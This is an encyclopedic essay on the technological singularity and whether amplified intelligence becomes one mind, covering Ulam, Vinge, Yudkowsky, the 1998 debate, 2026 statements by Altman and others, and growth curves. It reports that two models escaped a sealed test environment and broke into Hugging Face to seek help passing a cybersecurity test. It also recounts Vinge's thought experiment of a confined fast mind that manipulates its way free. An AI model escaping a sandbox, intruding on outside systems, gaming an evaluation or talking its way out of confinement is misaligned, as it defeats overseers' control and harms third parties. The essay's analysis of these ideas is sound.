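# The technological singularity and whether amplified intelligence becomes one mind or stays many

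## What the singularity claim says and what "one mind" could mean

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which technology creates superhuman intelligence and human forecasts stop working. Superhuman intelligence means an intellect of any kind that far exceeds the best human thinkers across most tasks. Human intelligence has produced all existing technology. If that technology ever produces something more intelligent than people, it can take over the work of inventing, probably at a faster pace, and people will struggle to predict what it invents.

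Writers on the singularity disagree about what the greater intelligence would be made of. Many expect a machine in a data center. Others expect people with much better tools, or a network of people and machines linked so tightly that the network itself starts to think. With enough linking, it is fair to ask whether the network is still many minds or has become one.

### A remark in an obituary

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity becomes infinite. For example, 1/x grows past every bound as x shrinks toward zero. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam is the first person known to have used the word in print about human history. In *John von Neumann*, a memoir of his late friend, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with von Neumann, who had worked on quantum theory, game theory and early electronic computers. They had discussed "the ever accelerating progress of technology",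 which seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Ulam wrote that human life in its familiar form could not continue past that point.

Ulam gives the idea one sentence, which doesn't mention intelligent machines. It comes between von Neumann's worry that later generations might stop valuing abstract science and a discussion of his sense of humor. Ulam doesn't make clear whether he or von Neumann chose the word "singularity".

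The adjective may matter more than it seems to. For a mathematician an "essential" singularity is a worse breakdown than the one in 1/x. The function e^(1/x) shoots off to infinity as x comes down to zero from above, and sinks to zero as x comes up from below. Over the complex numbers it takes every value except zero infinitely often, however close to x = 0 one looks. Ulam may have meant "essential" only in the everyday sense. But on the next page he describes von Neumann's way of forecasting politics as "a sort of analytic continuation", which is the technique for extending a function beyond the region where one knows it, and singularities are what block that technique. Read this way, the remark is about losing the ability to extrapolate, with speed as the cause. (Ulam adds that von Neumann's forecasts before the Second World War were mostly right, and that the fresh calamity he expected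 soon after it never came.)

Von Neumann's own writing on acceleration concerned powerful tools on a small planet. *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955) discussed nuclear energy, automation and climate control, and recommended patience and judgment over trying to hold back progress. He argued that until the early twentieth century industry could keep spreading into new territory, and this spare room acted as a safety factor, but that the room had since run out while technology kept speeding up.

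### Three claims under one name

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge was largely responsible for tying the singularity to superhuman minds. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) quoted Ulam's sentence and went well beyond it. By 2007 the word was used so broadly that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, sorted its users into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong version of it (Yudkowsky, 2007).

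One claim is that technological change accelerates, because technology helps to make more technology. People expect too little change, on this view, because they assume the future will bring roughly as much as they have seen in their own lifetimes. In the strong version, which Yudkowsky links to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the change follows curves so smooth that a careful forecaster can predict when AI will arrive.

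Another claim is about unpredictability, which Yudkowsky called the event horizon, after the boundary around a black hole that light cannot escape. It holds that humans have been the smartest beings on Earth for a hundred thousand years, and that a world in which they no longer are will be stranger than most science fiction. In the strong version, nobody can predict that world at all, just as nobody could predict the chess computer Deep Blue's moves without playing as well as Deep Blue.

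The idea of a runaway, or intelligence explosion, goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In this scenario, smarter minds design still smarter minds, and each round takes less time. Yudkowsky's strong version adds a threshold, modeled on a nuclear chain reaction. Each improvement must set off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is 0.9, a chain dies out after about ten improvements in total. If it is above 1, the chain keeps growing until it meets some physical limit.

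Yudkowsky pointed out that the modest claims support one another but the strong ones contradict one another. For example, someone who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of superhuman AI to 2099 is predicting the behavior of minds that are supposed to be unpredictable. That person is also assuming that those minds will work no faster than the human engineers who set the trend.

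Even the modest claims can come true separately. For decades, chips improved by larger and larger steps while human engineers ran the design work and manufacturers planned years ahead around the trend. That was acceleration without a runaway or much unpredictability. Unpredictability could also occur alone. Suppose a laboratory builds one mind somewhat above human genius, and nobody, including the new mind, ever manages to build a better one. Technology might continue at its old speed, but forecasters would struggle because they couldn't predict what the most intelligent participant in business and politics would do. A runaway could also have little effect beyond the AI system itself. The system might redesign itself a thousand times in a month while drug trials still took years and power stations a decade, so the rest of the world would neither speed up much nor become much harder to predict.

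Absolute unpredictability looks like the easiest of the strong versions to attack. A poor chess player can't predict Deep Blue's next move but can safely bet that Deep Blue will win. Similarly, anyone who knows a superior mind's goal can often predict the outcome without predicting the steps, but it may be that nobody knows the goal.

Yudkowsky also credited Vinge with coining the word, and took unpredictability to be its original meaning. The credit is wrong, because Ulam's memoir came 35 years before Vinge's essay. Yudkowsky was more accurate about the meaning, since Ulam's sentence combines acceleration with a limit on foresight, and the idea of a runaway was added later.

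### Amplified people and separate machines

None of the three claims requires a thinking machine separate from people. Yudkowsky illustrated the feedback with people who have computers wired to their brains and would probably use their extra intelligence to design the next generation of the wiring. This is a case of intelligence amplification (IA), which means raising human intellectual performance with tools, interfaces and networks rather than building a separate artificial mind.

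A driver using a navigation app is an everyday example. The app maps every street and tracks the traffic, the driver knows where to go and why, and together they find their way through a strange city better than the driver could alone. The trip still depends on the driver. A driverless taxi takes the other approach, in which a separate system does the whole job.

People can easily cross the line between the two without noticing. A driver who obeys every instruction from the software without looking up only operates the car, even though the software hasn't changed. Whether a tool counts as amplification therefore depends on how much of the judgment stays with the person, which can't be determined from the product alone.

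AI models can fall on either side of this distinction. *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025), an essay by the head of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, described systems that "significantly amplify the output of people using them", which is IA. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reported that by December 2026 Altman was pointing to companies that consist of two or three founders and an enormous fleet of AI agents, meaning AI models that use tools and pursue a task over many steps. One could describe such a company as three highly amplified people or as a large artificial workforce with three people on top. Which description fits better depends on who makes the day-to-day decisions.

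### Four things "one mind" could mean

"One mind" is at least as hard to define as "singularity". A company that builds airliners can finish several a week, even though no employee could design and assemble one alone, and probably none could explain every part. This is collective intelligence, a group's ability to achieve what its best member cannot achieve alone. If that is enough to make a group a single mind, then such minds have existed for thousands of years.

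The company may also be a group agent, meaning a group organized so that it holds beliefs and goals of its own and acts on them. It signs contracts and sticks to a ten-year plan that can outlast everyone who drew it up. The board may settle on a plan that was no director's favorite. But neither skill nor this kind of unity guarantees the other. If the divisions feud, hoard parts and lobby against each other, the company may still build airliners, but it will be hard to name any goal it pursues as a whole. And a firm with one clear goal and strict discipline can make worse decisions than its best engineer would have made alone.

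In a much more demanding sense, "one mind" means one stream of consciousness. When an engineer at the company has a toothache, the engineer in the next office doesn't feel it. Few people believe that the company itself is a further subject that feels the toothache and also enjoys the coffee next door. It might be, but its order book and ten-year plan wouldn't show it. A group could in principle behave like one very capable person even if only its members were conscious.

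Finally, "one mind" can loosely mean unified control. A singleton is a world order with one decision-maker at the top, whether a machine, a state or an alliance. The airliner company is far from being a singleton, since it has rivals that can undercut it and regulators who can ground its planes. If it bought every rival and then every government, it would control the world, but its staff would still be separate people with private thoughts, and its owner might be of average intelligence.

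People who make predictions about the singularity often switch between these senses. Kurzweil expects humans and computers to more or less merge around 2045 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). That merger might give every person a better tool, or it might turn billions of separate minds into one. The title of an interview on the show Cheeky Pint, *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026), is similarly ambiguous. A single superintelligence could be one program, any number of programs under one owner, or ten thousand copies of a model with the same goal. An antitrust law might deal with the single owner, but it would do little about the copies, which would still share a goal if ten thousand different companies owned them.

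### Has it happened already?

For most of its history the singularity was a forecast, but Altman's 2025 essay described it as already under way: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Takeoff is the field's term for the moment when AI begins to improve itself (Fortune, 2025), though Altman made clear that he did not yet mean fully automated self-improvement. He also described the process as gradual and, so far, "much less weird than it seems like it should be".

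Altman was blunter on July 25, 2026. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said in Morse's *Sam Altman* (2026), an episode of the podcast *Relentless*. "This is the moment." Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and later fell out with it, wrote much the same on X. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They were looking for material that would help them pass the test.

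Neither of Altman's sentences defines the singularity. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) took him to mean that AI can now improve itself, which is the runaway sense, and his critics mostly answered him on that reading. The most thorough reply, Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter's *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (2026), argued that today's models cannot make themselves smarter because training fixes a model's internal settings before anyone uses it. The model that broke into Hugging Face, for example, learned nothing from doing so. Making a smarter model requires a new training run, which people have to start and supply with data. Riemer and Peter also rejected the idea that machines could "surpass" humans, because there is no single scale for ranking the two. AI is far ahead on some tasks and hopeless at others that a child can do.

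The point about fixed settings proves less than Riemer and Peter want. Engineers can train a better next generation without rewiring their own brains. A runaway requires AI that does the work of producing its successor, and Riemer and Peter grant that models already generate training data and write code for the systems around them. Their better objection is that people still start and steer each round, so the process does not yet run on its own. As for the ladder, a system could meet the definition of superhuman intelligence by beating the best humans at most tasks, even if it didn't resemble a human at all.

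Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech, applied a different standard. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that in a real singularity AI would escape human control, set its own goals and sustain itself. At Hugging Face the models were pursuing a task that people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down. That is a sensible reason not to call the incident an awakening. But Jackson's standard is stricter than any of the three claims, since a runaway could proceed entirely on goals that people had assigned.

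Other people who say that the singularity has begun mean something closer to acceleration. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the singularity "wildly unevenly distributed" in a passage that Tabarrok (2026) reposted in September in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*. Aaronson still unloads the dishwasher, but he doesn't expect ever again to prove a theorem because anyone needs him to. He asked whether the news of the previous few weeks, sent back twenty years, would have looked to him like the start of a singularity, and he thought it plainly would. This is a decent test of how surprising things have become, but it can't distinguish runaway growth from a very fast stretch of ordinary progress.

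In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told an audience of economists at the International Monetary Fund's meeting that "the singularity is here". In *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) said this meant that all of science will speed up. His evidence included AI solutions to famous open problems in mathematics, viruses that researchers had designed with AI, and Anthropic's own researchers, who were producing almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. Clark quoted Vinge on the point where old models fail, and then gave the economists a forecast. The forecast is consistent with the acceleration reading, but the strict unpredictability reading would rule out any forecast. Clark and Altman also both help to run companies that sell the technology, a problem that Clark, at least, raises by calling himself both a narrator of events in AI and one of the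 people who cause them.

By December Altman had apparently moved the date back. In July he had placed himself in the singularity, but on a podcast released on December 6 he put humanity "on the eve of the singularity". Neither statement can be checked because, as Sanders noted, there is no agreed threshold. Altman also described "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that improves AI) as a button nobody has yet pushed, and said his confidence that nothing would go wrong for people was "not super-high". He thereby conceded Riemer and Peter's best point. He then called for limits on how far AI may outgrow people, so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future". In effect, he wants governments to hold off the singularity in the unpredictability sense. He doesn't think the limits have to be permanent, because he expects amplification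 to make people more intelligent ("I think people will get smarter").

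## Vinge's argument and his four routes to superhuman intelligence

Vinge taught at San Diego State University and won several Hugo Awards for his science fiction. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a short January 1983 editorial in Omni magazine as his first attempt at the singularity in print. Ten years later he gave the full argument at a NASA symposium. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) forecast that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and added, "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." Whole Earth Review printed a slightly different version that winter as *Technological Singularity*.

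Vinge thought von Neumann had been talking about ordinary progress that kept getting faster. He didn't consider that enough for a singularity. Without superhuman minds, he wrote, people would get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed.

### The argument and its four premises

Vinge never numbered his premises, but the argument needs four:

1. Computer hardware will go on improving at about the pace of recent decades.
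2. Given enough hardware, at least one of several lines of research will produce an intelligence greater than any human's.
3. That intelligence will speed up technical progress, including the creation of still greater intelligences on a still shorter schedule.
4. Competition will defeat any attempt to prevent this.

From these he got a date. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

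The hardware premise depends on how far computers were from matching the human brain. In August 1992 the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation held a workshop on building a machine that thinks. Some participants believed that the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's computing power. Most agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that parity was ten to forty years away. A few suspected that single neurons compute far more than people assumed, and that the machines might therefore be short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, a factor of a thousand takes about fifteen years and a factor of ten billion takes about fifty. Parity would then come around 2007 on the optimists' estimate and around 2042 on the pessimists', which is outside Vinge's window. The optimists have the better record so far. Vinge (2010)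 told an AI conference that computers had reached petaflops speeds (a quadrillion operations per second) and still seemed to be on Moravec's curve.

Better hardware alone doesn't produce a mind, but Vinge took confidence from having four routes to one. That is reasonable if the routes are independent. Four unrelated projects with a 30% chance each give a 76% chance that at least one succeeds. But Vinge wrote that three of the routes needed better computers, and in notes he added to *Technological Singularity* in 2003, he said that the fourth did too, at least indirectly. If a single obstacle can block all four routes, they are little better than one. By 2003 he had also identified software as a good candidate for that obstacle.

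Vinge supported the claim about speed by comparing humans with other animals. Animals mostly adapt as fast as natural selection works, because each solution has to be tried out in the real world. Humans can run the experiment in their heads, often thousands of times faster. A mind that runs such simulations much faster than we do should open a similar gap between itself and us. It could also work on designing a better mind, which is the runaway process that I. J. Good had described in 1965. The comparison works best for problems that a mind can solve by simulation. A plant breeder may still have to wait through a winter to learn how well a new wheat survives it.

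Vinge defended the premise about competition with the fewest qualifications. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids one only ensures that somebody else gets it first. He thought this would hold even if every government understood the danger and was in deadly fear of it. I think this is the weakest of the four premises. It explains why one country's ban would fail, but it gives much less reason to think a ban would fail if rivals adopted it together and could check compliance, especially if they believed the winner would lose control of what it built. Vinge himself gave an example in 2003, when he imagined two states racing toward superhuman power and surrendering all human judgment in the last hours. Two governments that saw the race that way would have a reason to stop it that they don't have with ordinary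 automation. Altman's call in December 2026 for limits on how far AI may outgrow people only makes sense if Vinge was wrong about this.

### Four routes, and why amplification looked easier

The route most people think of is a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Vinge spent little time on it. He wrote that if engineers can build a machine as intelligent as a human, there is little doubt that they can build a more intelligent one shortly afterward.

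In the network route, large computer networks and the people who use them "wake up" together. Vinge thought work on the Internet was moving faster than anything else on his list and might produce the singularity first. His evidence was USENET, a worldwide system of discussion groups. He believed the computer systems of 1993 would have broken down under their own complexity if the people who ran them hadn't had this "group mind" to consult. USENET was a good example of collective intelligence, but it wasn't even a group agent, so it was a long way from waking up.

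The other two routes start from a single person. Human-computer interfaces might become so intimate that their users count as superhumanly intelligent, or biologists might improve the human brain directly.

Vinge called work on networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification" and thought it was very likely a much easier route than pure AI. Evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans, so building on human abilities should be easier than working out what a human mind is and then constructing one from nothing. He also offered two biological precedents, which he admitted were conjectural. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith had speculated that life began as an adjunct to growing crystals, and the biologist Lynn Margulis had argued that cooperation between organisms is a great driving force in evolution. In both cases, the new thing grows out of the old one rather than replacing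 it from outside.

This was a sensible argument in 1993, but Vinge assumed that AI researchers would have to understand the mind before they could build one. The developers of today's language models instead trained them on an enormous body of human writing, so the models also started with problems that humans had already solved. Connecting computers to the brain remained difficult, as Vinge's own list of amplification projects suggested it would.

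By September 1998, Vinge had changed his view of which routes were most likely. In an email to the Extropians list, a forum for people who wanted to use technology to overcome human limits, he ranked a very fast takeoff from fine-grained distributed systems, meaning huge numbers of small networked processors, as the most likely. Second was no singularity at all, because nobody learns to manage complex software. Amplification tied for third with "Metaman", the writer Gregory Stock's picture of humanity and its machines as one superorganism. Vinge recalled that an audience member at a 1982 conference had said this version had happened centuries ago. By 2010 he was calling the fine-grained route "Digital Gaia". It would put sensors and logic into people and everything they make, and he considered it a clear and credible path.

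Vinge had hoped that amplification would also be safer, but he couldn't convince himself that it would. It might create what he called a rather sinister elite, and humans have evolved over millions of years to treat competition as deadly. A machine designed from scratch might be kinder. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) credited his friend Mike Gannis with a good version of this worry. Gannis said that if people are going to turn themselves into gods, he would trust only one person to go first, and he patted himself on the chest.

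Vinge accepted the danger but still favored amplification, because it might let human researchers keep up with events near the runaway. To reduce the danger, he proposed encouraging public research and spreading the benefits as widely as possible. He described humanity as "already a greater-than-human source of wisdom", and thought technology could draw on it step by step. Spreading the benefits would help with the problem of the elite, but less with the evolved habits, because it gives more power to people who all have them.

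### Fast minds and different minds

The nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines and using their results safely. Vinge answered with a thought experiment in which you are locked in your house, with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times slower than you do. You have a year to plan for every 32 seconds that pass for them, and sooner or later you will come up with "helpful advice" that happens to set you free. He also doubted that building rules into the machine would work, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able than an unrestricted rival, and competition would favor the rival.

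The prisoner in this story has an ordinary human mind that runs fast, which Vinge called weak superhumanity. Strong superhumanity would be a different kind of mind. To illustrate the difference, he imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of living would add up to any human insight. Presumably it wouldn't, though in the NASA text he added that the result might be different if the dog's mind were cleverly rewired first. He thought most speculation about superintelligence considered only the weak kind, and that thinking about the strong kind would give better guesses about the future.

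The example shows that speed and quality are different, but not that a mind could be as far above ours as ours is above a dog's. A thousand years of human living has added up to a great deal because people write things down and their successors build on them. This ability may be a threshold that people have crossed and dogs have not, with nothing comparable above it. Robin Hanson made much the same objection in 1998.

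### Selves that merge and split

Vinge wrote that a strongly superhuman intelligence would likely be a Society of Mind, the AI researcher Marvin Minsky's name for a mind composed of many simpler agents. Some components might be as intelligent as people and do nothing but process signals. Others might be humanlike but so single-minded that we would put them in a mental hospital today. Vinge suggested that such an outcome could be scarier than extinction.

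The boundaries between minds would also change. Strongly superhuman entities would communicate at many different rates, some far higher than speech or writing allows. Vinge asked what happens "when pieces of ego can be copied and merged" and when self-awareness can grow or shrink to suit the problem. He wondered whether the capacity of the connection between minds might determine where one self ends and another begins.

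Vinge's fullest account is an essay for a 1996 science fiction convention, which he attached to his replies in the 1998 debate. It starts with bacteria, which compete and eat one another but also exchange genes across an immense range of types, so a useful trait can outlive the cell in which it arose. Corporations, his next example, can also change size by growing, merging and breaking up, and few people die when one fails. Vinge then imagines a worldwide network of billions of nodes, many of them superhuman, in which identities constantly change. Very large organisms would form, work on an extremely complex problem for a while, and then split into "smaller souls", perhaps of human size, for jobs that require mobility or where communications are poor.

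Suppose ten such minds merge for a month to design a spacecraft. Six of them then separate to crew it, because the radio delay makes a shared mind impractical, and the other four stay merged. There was one mind during the design work, and now there are seven. Vinge would probably say that whether amplified intelligence is one mind or many depends on when you count.

David Brin, another science fiction writer, took part in the 1998 debate and disliked the idea of a macro-being that absorbs everyone and thinks one thought at a time. He preferred a future in which people stay individuals and also contribute to a new layer of planetary consciousness. Vinge offered the 1996 essay as one of his own candidates, and in it neither absorption nor separation is permanent. His fiction had once come closer to a single merger. Finney (1998), in *Re*, noted that the singularity in Vinge's novel *Marooned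 in Realtime* comes from telepathy-like technology that creates a group mind, and doesn't appear to come from advanced AI.

The two texts of the 1993 essay differ slightly. In the NASA version, a network and its users may wake up as "a superhumanly intelligent entity", and in the magazine version as "entities". I wouldn't conclude much from one plural, but it fits the rest of what Vinge wrote.

The bacteria and the corporations show that knowledge can move freely between competitors and that organizations can change size. But employees of merged companies don't gain each other's memories, so neither example shows whether selves in the ordinary sense could combine. Vinge also assumed that a large mind would split when splitting was efficient, but managers of large companies often resist such splits. He seems to have seen the difficulty. In 2010 he compared the coming era to the Cambrian explosion,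 when a great variety of complex animals appeared about half a billion years ago, and said that a major question was whether the possible varieties of mind would appear at all or whether "first-movers" would block them.

Vinge was both frightened and hopeful. If networked computers spread into enough everyday things, he wrote, it might seem as if "our artifacts as a whole had suddenly awakened". The posthuman era would follow within a month or two, or a day or two. He would have been more comfortable watching from a thousand years away. He also thought that people in such a closely connected world might truly know one another, but that from another angle this looked a lot like his worst case. In his gentler 1996 essay, he still called the world he described frightening, because it takes away the persistent self, but he thought it needn't be cruel.

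Even a person who got everything they wanted would face this problem. Vinge argued that a mind which stays the same size can't live forever, because after a few thousand years it would resemble a repeating tape loop. It has to grow, and once it has grown enough, it may feel little kinship with the person it started as. Michael Lorrey suggested on the Extropians list that the singularity would keep receding like a horizon, since people who amplify themselves will also see further. Vinge agreed that it might look that way to them. But the horizon comparison implies that the traveler stays the same, and Vinge compared the change to an embryo's growth into a child. The child includes everything the embryo was, yet it would be odd to say that the embryo had moved along to better things.

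### The 1998 debate

In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson explained that he wanted to keep people on one subject long enough to examine it. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, and 13 did. Vinge answered them, and an open discussion followed on the Extropians list from September 6 to 20.

Vinge first reduced his position to the claims that a few more years of technical progress could plausibly produce superhuman intelligence, and that this intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. These claims are much more modest than the claim that the human era would end shortly afterward.

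Most of the criticism was about whether people could understand a world with superhumans in it. Vinge had compared humans in that world to goldfish in ours. Hanson, an economist, replied that goldfish fail to understand us because they can't think abstractly. People can think abstractly and have sciences of mind, so they should be able to grasp the general nature of much more capable minds. Vinge admitted that he had no decisive argument against this. He still intuitively favored the strong claim that people could not understand such a world, but he found a "level-headed" picture more plausible than he once had. Most human mental activity is unconscious, and perhaps the self-aware part of a superhuman would be no deeper than a person, with an extraordinarily good intuition underneath. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", but noted that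 Vinge still liked the word.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that if the strong claim were true and nothing about the world after the singularity could be known, nobody would have any reason to try to make that world go well. He thought its creators' values would tell us a good deal about it. Vinge partly agreed on the practical point and said that if the transition was slow, speculating about superhumans would be a matter of life and death. The physicist Michael Nielsen added that some limits bind any intelligence. For example, relativity seems to forbid signals faster than light, and computer scientists have proved that no efficient method exists for certain problems. Vinge agreed that some clear goals would remain out of reach.

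Nielsen also doubted that superhuman machines would dominate people. He argued that humans don't dominate bacteria in any sense that would matter to bacteria, because the two mostly have different interests. Vinge liked this argument and suggested that superintelligences might prefer to live on the surface of a neutron star, where data rates could be higher. He added that, unfortunately, second- and third-rate superhumans might still be stuck here with us.

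The two sides made less progress on the question of speed. Max More, a founder of the Extropian movement, argued that superintelligence wouldn't follow automatically from human-level AI, since the world already had billions of human-level intelligences and they hadn't made themselves much smarter. He added that even a true superintelligence would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slow institutions. Vinge responded mainly by describing a future in which AI never reached the human level, which didn't address More's argument about what would happen if it did. He still expected a very fast transition, but said he hoped for a slow one.

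Hanson disputed the growth claim. He argued that people make the easiest improvements first, so getting smarter may become harder about as fast as the mind working on it improves. Engineers had used better computers for decades without making Moore's law speed up. Vinge expected a near-vertical rise because machines would run simulations faster than brains can. Hanson replied that economic growth had accelerated enormously over a hundred thousand years with no faster brains, and that computers had then become enormously faster over a century with little effect on growth. Hal Finney, a programmer, suggested that computers were still too small a share of the world's total thinking to matter, and that this would change within a few decades. Hanson granted that this might be so and might give an economy that doubled about every two years, but he wasn't sure that would be fast enough for Vinge.

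Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, expected the singularity to leave out most of humanity. He thought the few who advanced rapidly would still depend on everybody else for power and supplies, which would hold them back. Vinge thought those few would soon have their own infrastructure. He didn't dispute that "singularity" suggests something becoming infinite, but he had only meant a place where a simple model stops working.

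Vinge's most self-critical reply was to Yudkowsky, who had argued with great enthusiasm that the singularity was both inevitable and good. Vinge wrote that he wanted to agree, and that this was a reason to be careful, because the same two claims had driven many of the most successful ideologies whether or not they were true. In his own essay, he claimed that the singularity was close to inevitable if it was possible at all, but he never promised that it would be good.

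Hanson was disappointed. He concluded that by "singularity" Vinge meant little more than big changes after superhumans arrive, and that the dramatic opinions about timing and speed were extras Vinge wouldn't defend. I think that is a bit hard on Vinge, who had openly conceded several points, but the two claims he fell back on are much easier to defend than the essay.

### How it might fail

Vinge wrote in 1993 that if no singularity was coming, hardware improvements would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people would be unable to automate the design work. The world would have excellent sound and video, but nothing would ever wake up. In his 2003 notes, he said the strongest argument against the singularity was that engineers might have all the hardware they need and never learn to organize it. He summed this up in a half-joking law, Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law, which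 says that the maximum effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware.

In symbols, E = k log H. Take a computer a million times as powerful as some starting machine. To make its software twice as effective, its owners need another factor of a million in hardware. That sounds like a wall, but it isn't quite one. As long as hardware keeps doubling on schedule, log H grows by the same amount every time, and software improves at a steady rate that passes any fixed level eventually, including the human one. So the law rules out an explosion more than it rules out superhuman intelligence. (Vinge admitted in 1998 that the law was a bungle as stated, since he hadn't said how to measure the effectiveness of software.)

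Real stagnation would also require hardware to stall, and in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) described how it could. In his scenario, large software projects fail more and more spectacularly. For instance, a bug in a fully automated air traffic system brings a dozen aircraft to the same point in the sky. Customers stop buying hardware that nobody can use properly, manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law fails without reaching any physical barrier. He called this the Age of Failed Dreams, and pictured nerds in retirement homes in 2040 asking where the singularity was.

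After that he thought the world might return to nuclear standoff, enter a long golden age, or go through a cycle of collapses and recoveries. He found the cycle much more plausible than the golden age and recommended self-sufficient settlements in space as insurance. He still considered the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome.

Vinge still didn't think it was safe. In 2005 he described a hard takeoff as one that takes perhaps less than a hundred hours, without obvious warning, and a soft takeoff as one that takes years. He found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard takeoff. *Signs of the singularity* (Vinge, 2008), an article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, gave two reasons for thinking a hard takeoff possible, in a passage that Gizmodo quoted. One was malicious code such as the Slammer worm, which had spread across the Internet within minutes in 2003.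 The other was the rise of humans, who could change things orders of magnitude faster than other animals. Both examples show that very fast change can happen, but a worm spreads by copying itself and doesn't get smarter. Vinge did expect mature superintelligences to keep people around as a backup that works without massive connectivity. When someone at the 2007 talk asked how long AI would be smart enough to exterminate us but not yet wise enough to keep us, he answered, "About four hours" (Long Now Foundation, 2007).

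### The signs and dates in late 2026

Vinge's 1998 reply to More contains his best test of whether the singularity was coming. If people kept building software by deterministic engineering, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they turned to non-deterministic, biological methods for very powerful hardware, he thought the singularity was likely. In that case, the most powerful systems in ten or fifteen years might best be described in animal terms. He didn't think unpredictability would rule out using such systems for life-critical work, since people had relied on animals for it before, and he cited Lassie as an example.

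This was a very good prediction. From about 2012, neural networks, which engineers train on examples rather than program rule by rule, took over AI research. Developers now study the behavior of their finished models by experiment, much as they would study an animal's. Demand for hardware hasn't collapsed either, because AI companies can use about as much as they can buy.

Another of Vinge's signs was that automation would take over higher and higher levels of work, leaving truly productive work to a shrinking elite. Aaronson's remark about theorems shows how this would look to a member of that elite. Vinge also looked for lasting unemployment rather than jobs moving to new sectors, and a year or two of rapid progress is too short to tell which is happening.

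Some criticism of Vinge's dates has been unfair. The Long Now Foundation (2004) reported a talk in which the novelist Bruce Sterling said that the singularity was showing its age, since it was almost 2005 and the world was still intelligible. But Vinge had said he would be surprised by a singularity before 2005, so he expected the world to be intelligible in 2004. The abstract of his essay is easier to fault. In it he predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and that deadline passed in March 2023. He gave exact years in the text because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been saying "thirty years" for thirty years. Vinge stood by those years in 2003 and again in 2010, and he died in March 2024.

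As of December 2026, four years of the window remain. Whether the event has already happened depends partly on which of his definitions one uses. In 1993 he required only "greater-than-human intelligence", and AI models have now solved mathematical problems that the best human mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. By 2007 he required creatures that surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension", and no existing model does that. The runaway, which he called the essence of the singularity, hasn't clearly started either, since people still steer each round of AI development.

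## Growth curves: exponential, hyperbolic and S-shaped

Whether growth can run away depends on how the growth rate changes as the growing thing gets bigger. The rate can stay the same, fall or rise, and each case produces a different curve. Hanson objected to Vinge that improvements might get harder about as fast as minds got better, which would keep the rate from rising.

### Three savings accounts

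An account opens with $1,000 and pays 1% a year, compounded continuously. With N for the balance and r for the interest rate,

dN/dt = rN, so N = N₀ exp(rt).

This is exponential growth. The balance doubles every 69 years, however large it gets, and stands at $2,718 after a century. It eventually passes any given sum but never becomes infinite. No date on the curve is special, and the "knee" where it seems to take off depends on the scale of the chart's vertical axis.

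A second bank dislikes large accounts and cuts the rate as the balance nears a ceiling K of $10,000:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K).

This gives the S-shaped, or logistic, curve. Growth in dollars is fastest at half the ceiling and then slows. While N is small, the bracket is close to 1 and the two equations are nearly identical. After a century this account holds $2,320, so it still looks much like the first one. A customer with only the early statements is very unlikely to work out where the ceiling is, or whether there is one.

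A third bank rewards size. It pays 1% on a balance of $1,000, 2% on $2,000, 4% on $4,000, and so on. This is hyperbolic growth, and its general form is

dN/dt = aN^(1+e), with e above zero, so N = [ea(t₀ − t)]^(−1/e).

The bank's rule is the case e = 1. The first doubling takes 50 years, the second 25 and the third 12.5. Infinitely many of these shrinking intervals fit into 100 years, so the formula reaches infinity at t₀, the end of year 100. The balance is $100,000 one year before t₀ and about $36 million one day before.

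Any e above zero produces such a date. The time left is 1 divided by the product of e and the current growth rate, so with an e of 0.01 the same account would need 10,000 years. Only this curve of the three has a singularity in the mathematical sense. But no bank could pay out an infinite sum, so real growth has to stop following the hyperbola before that date, and the formula can't be used to predict when. If the bank fails when the balance reaches $8,000, the date is still 12.5 years away and the interest rate has only risen to 8%.

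### The population as a single player

The most famous hyperbola of this kind describes world population. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated that the population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

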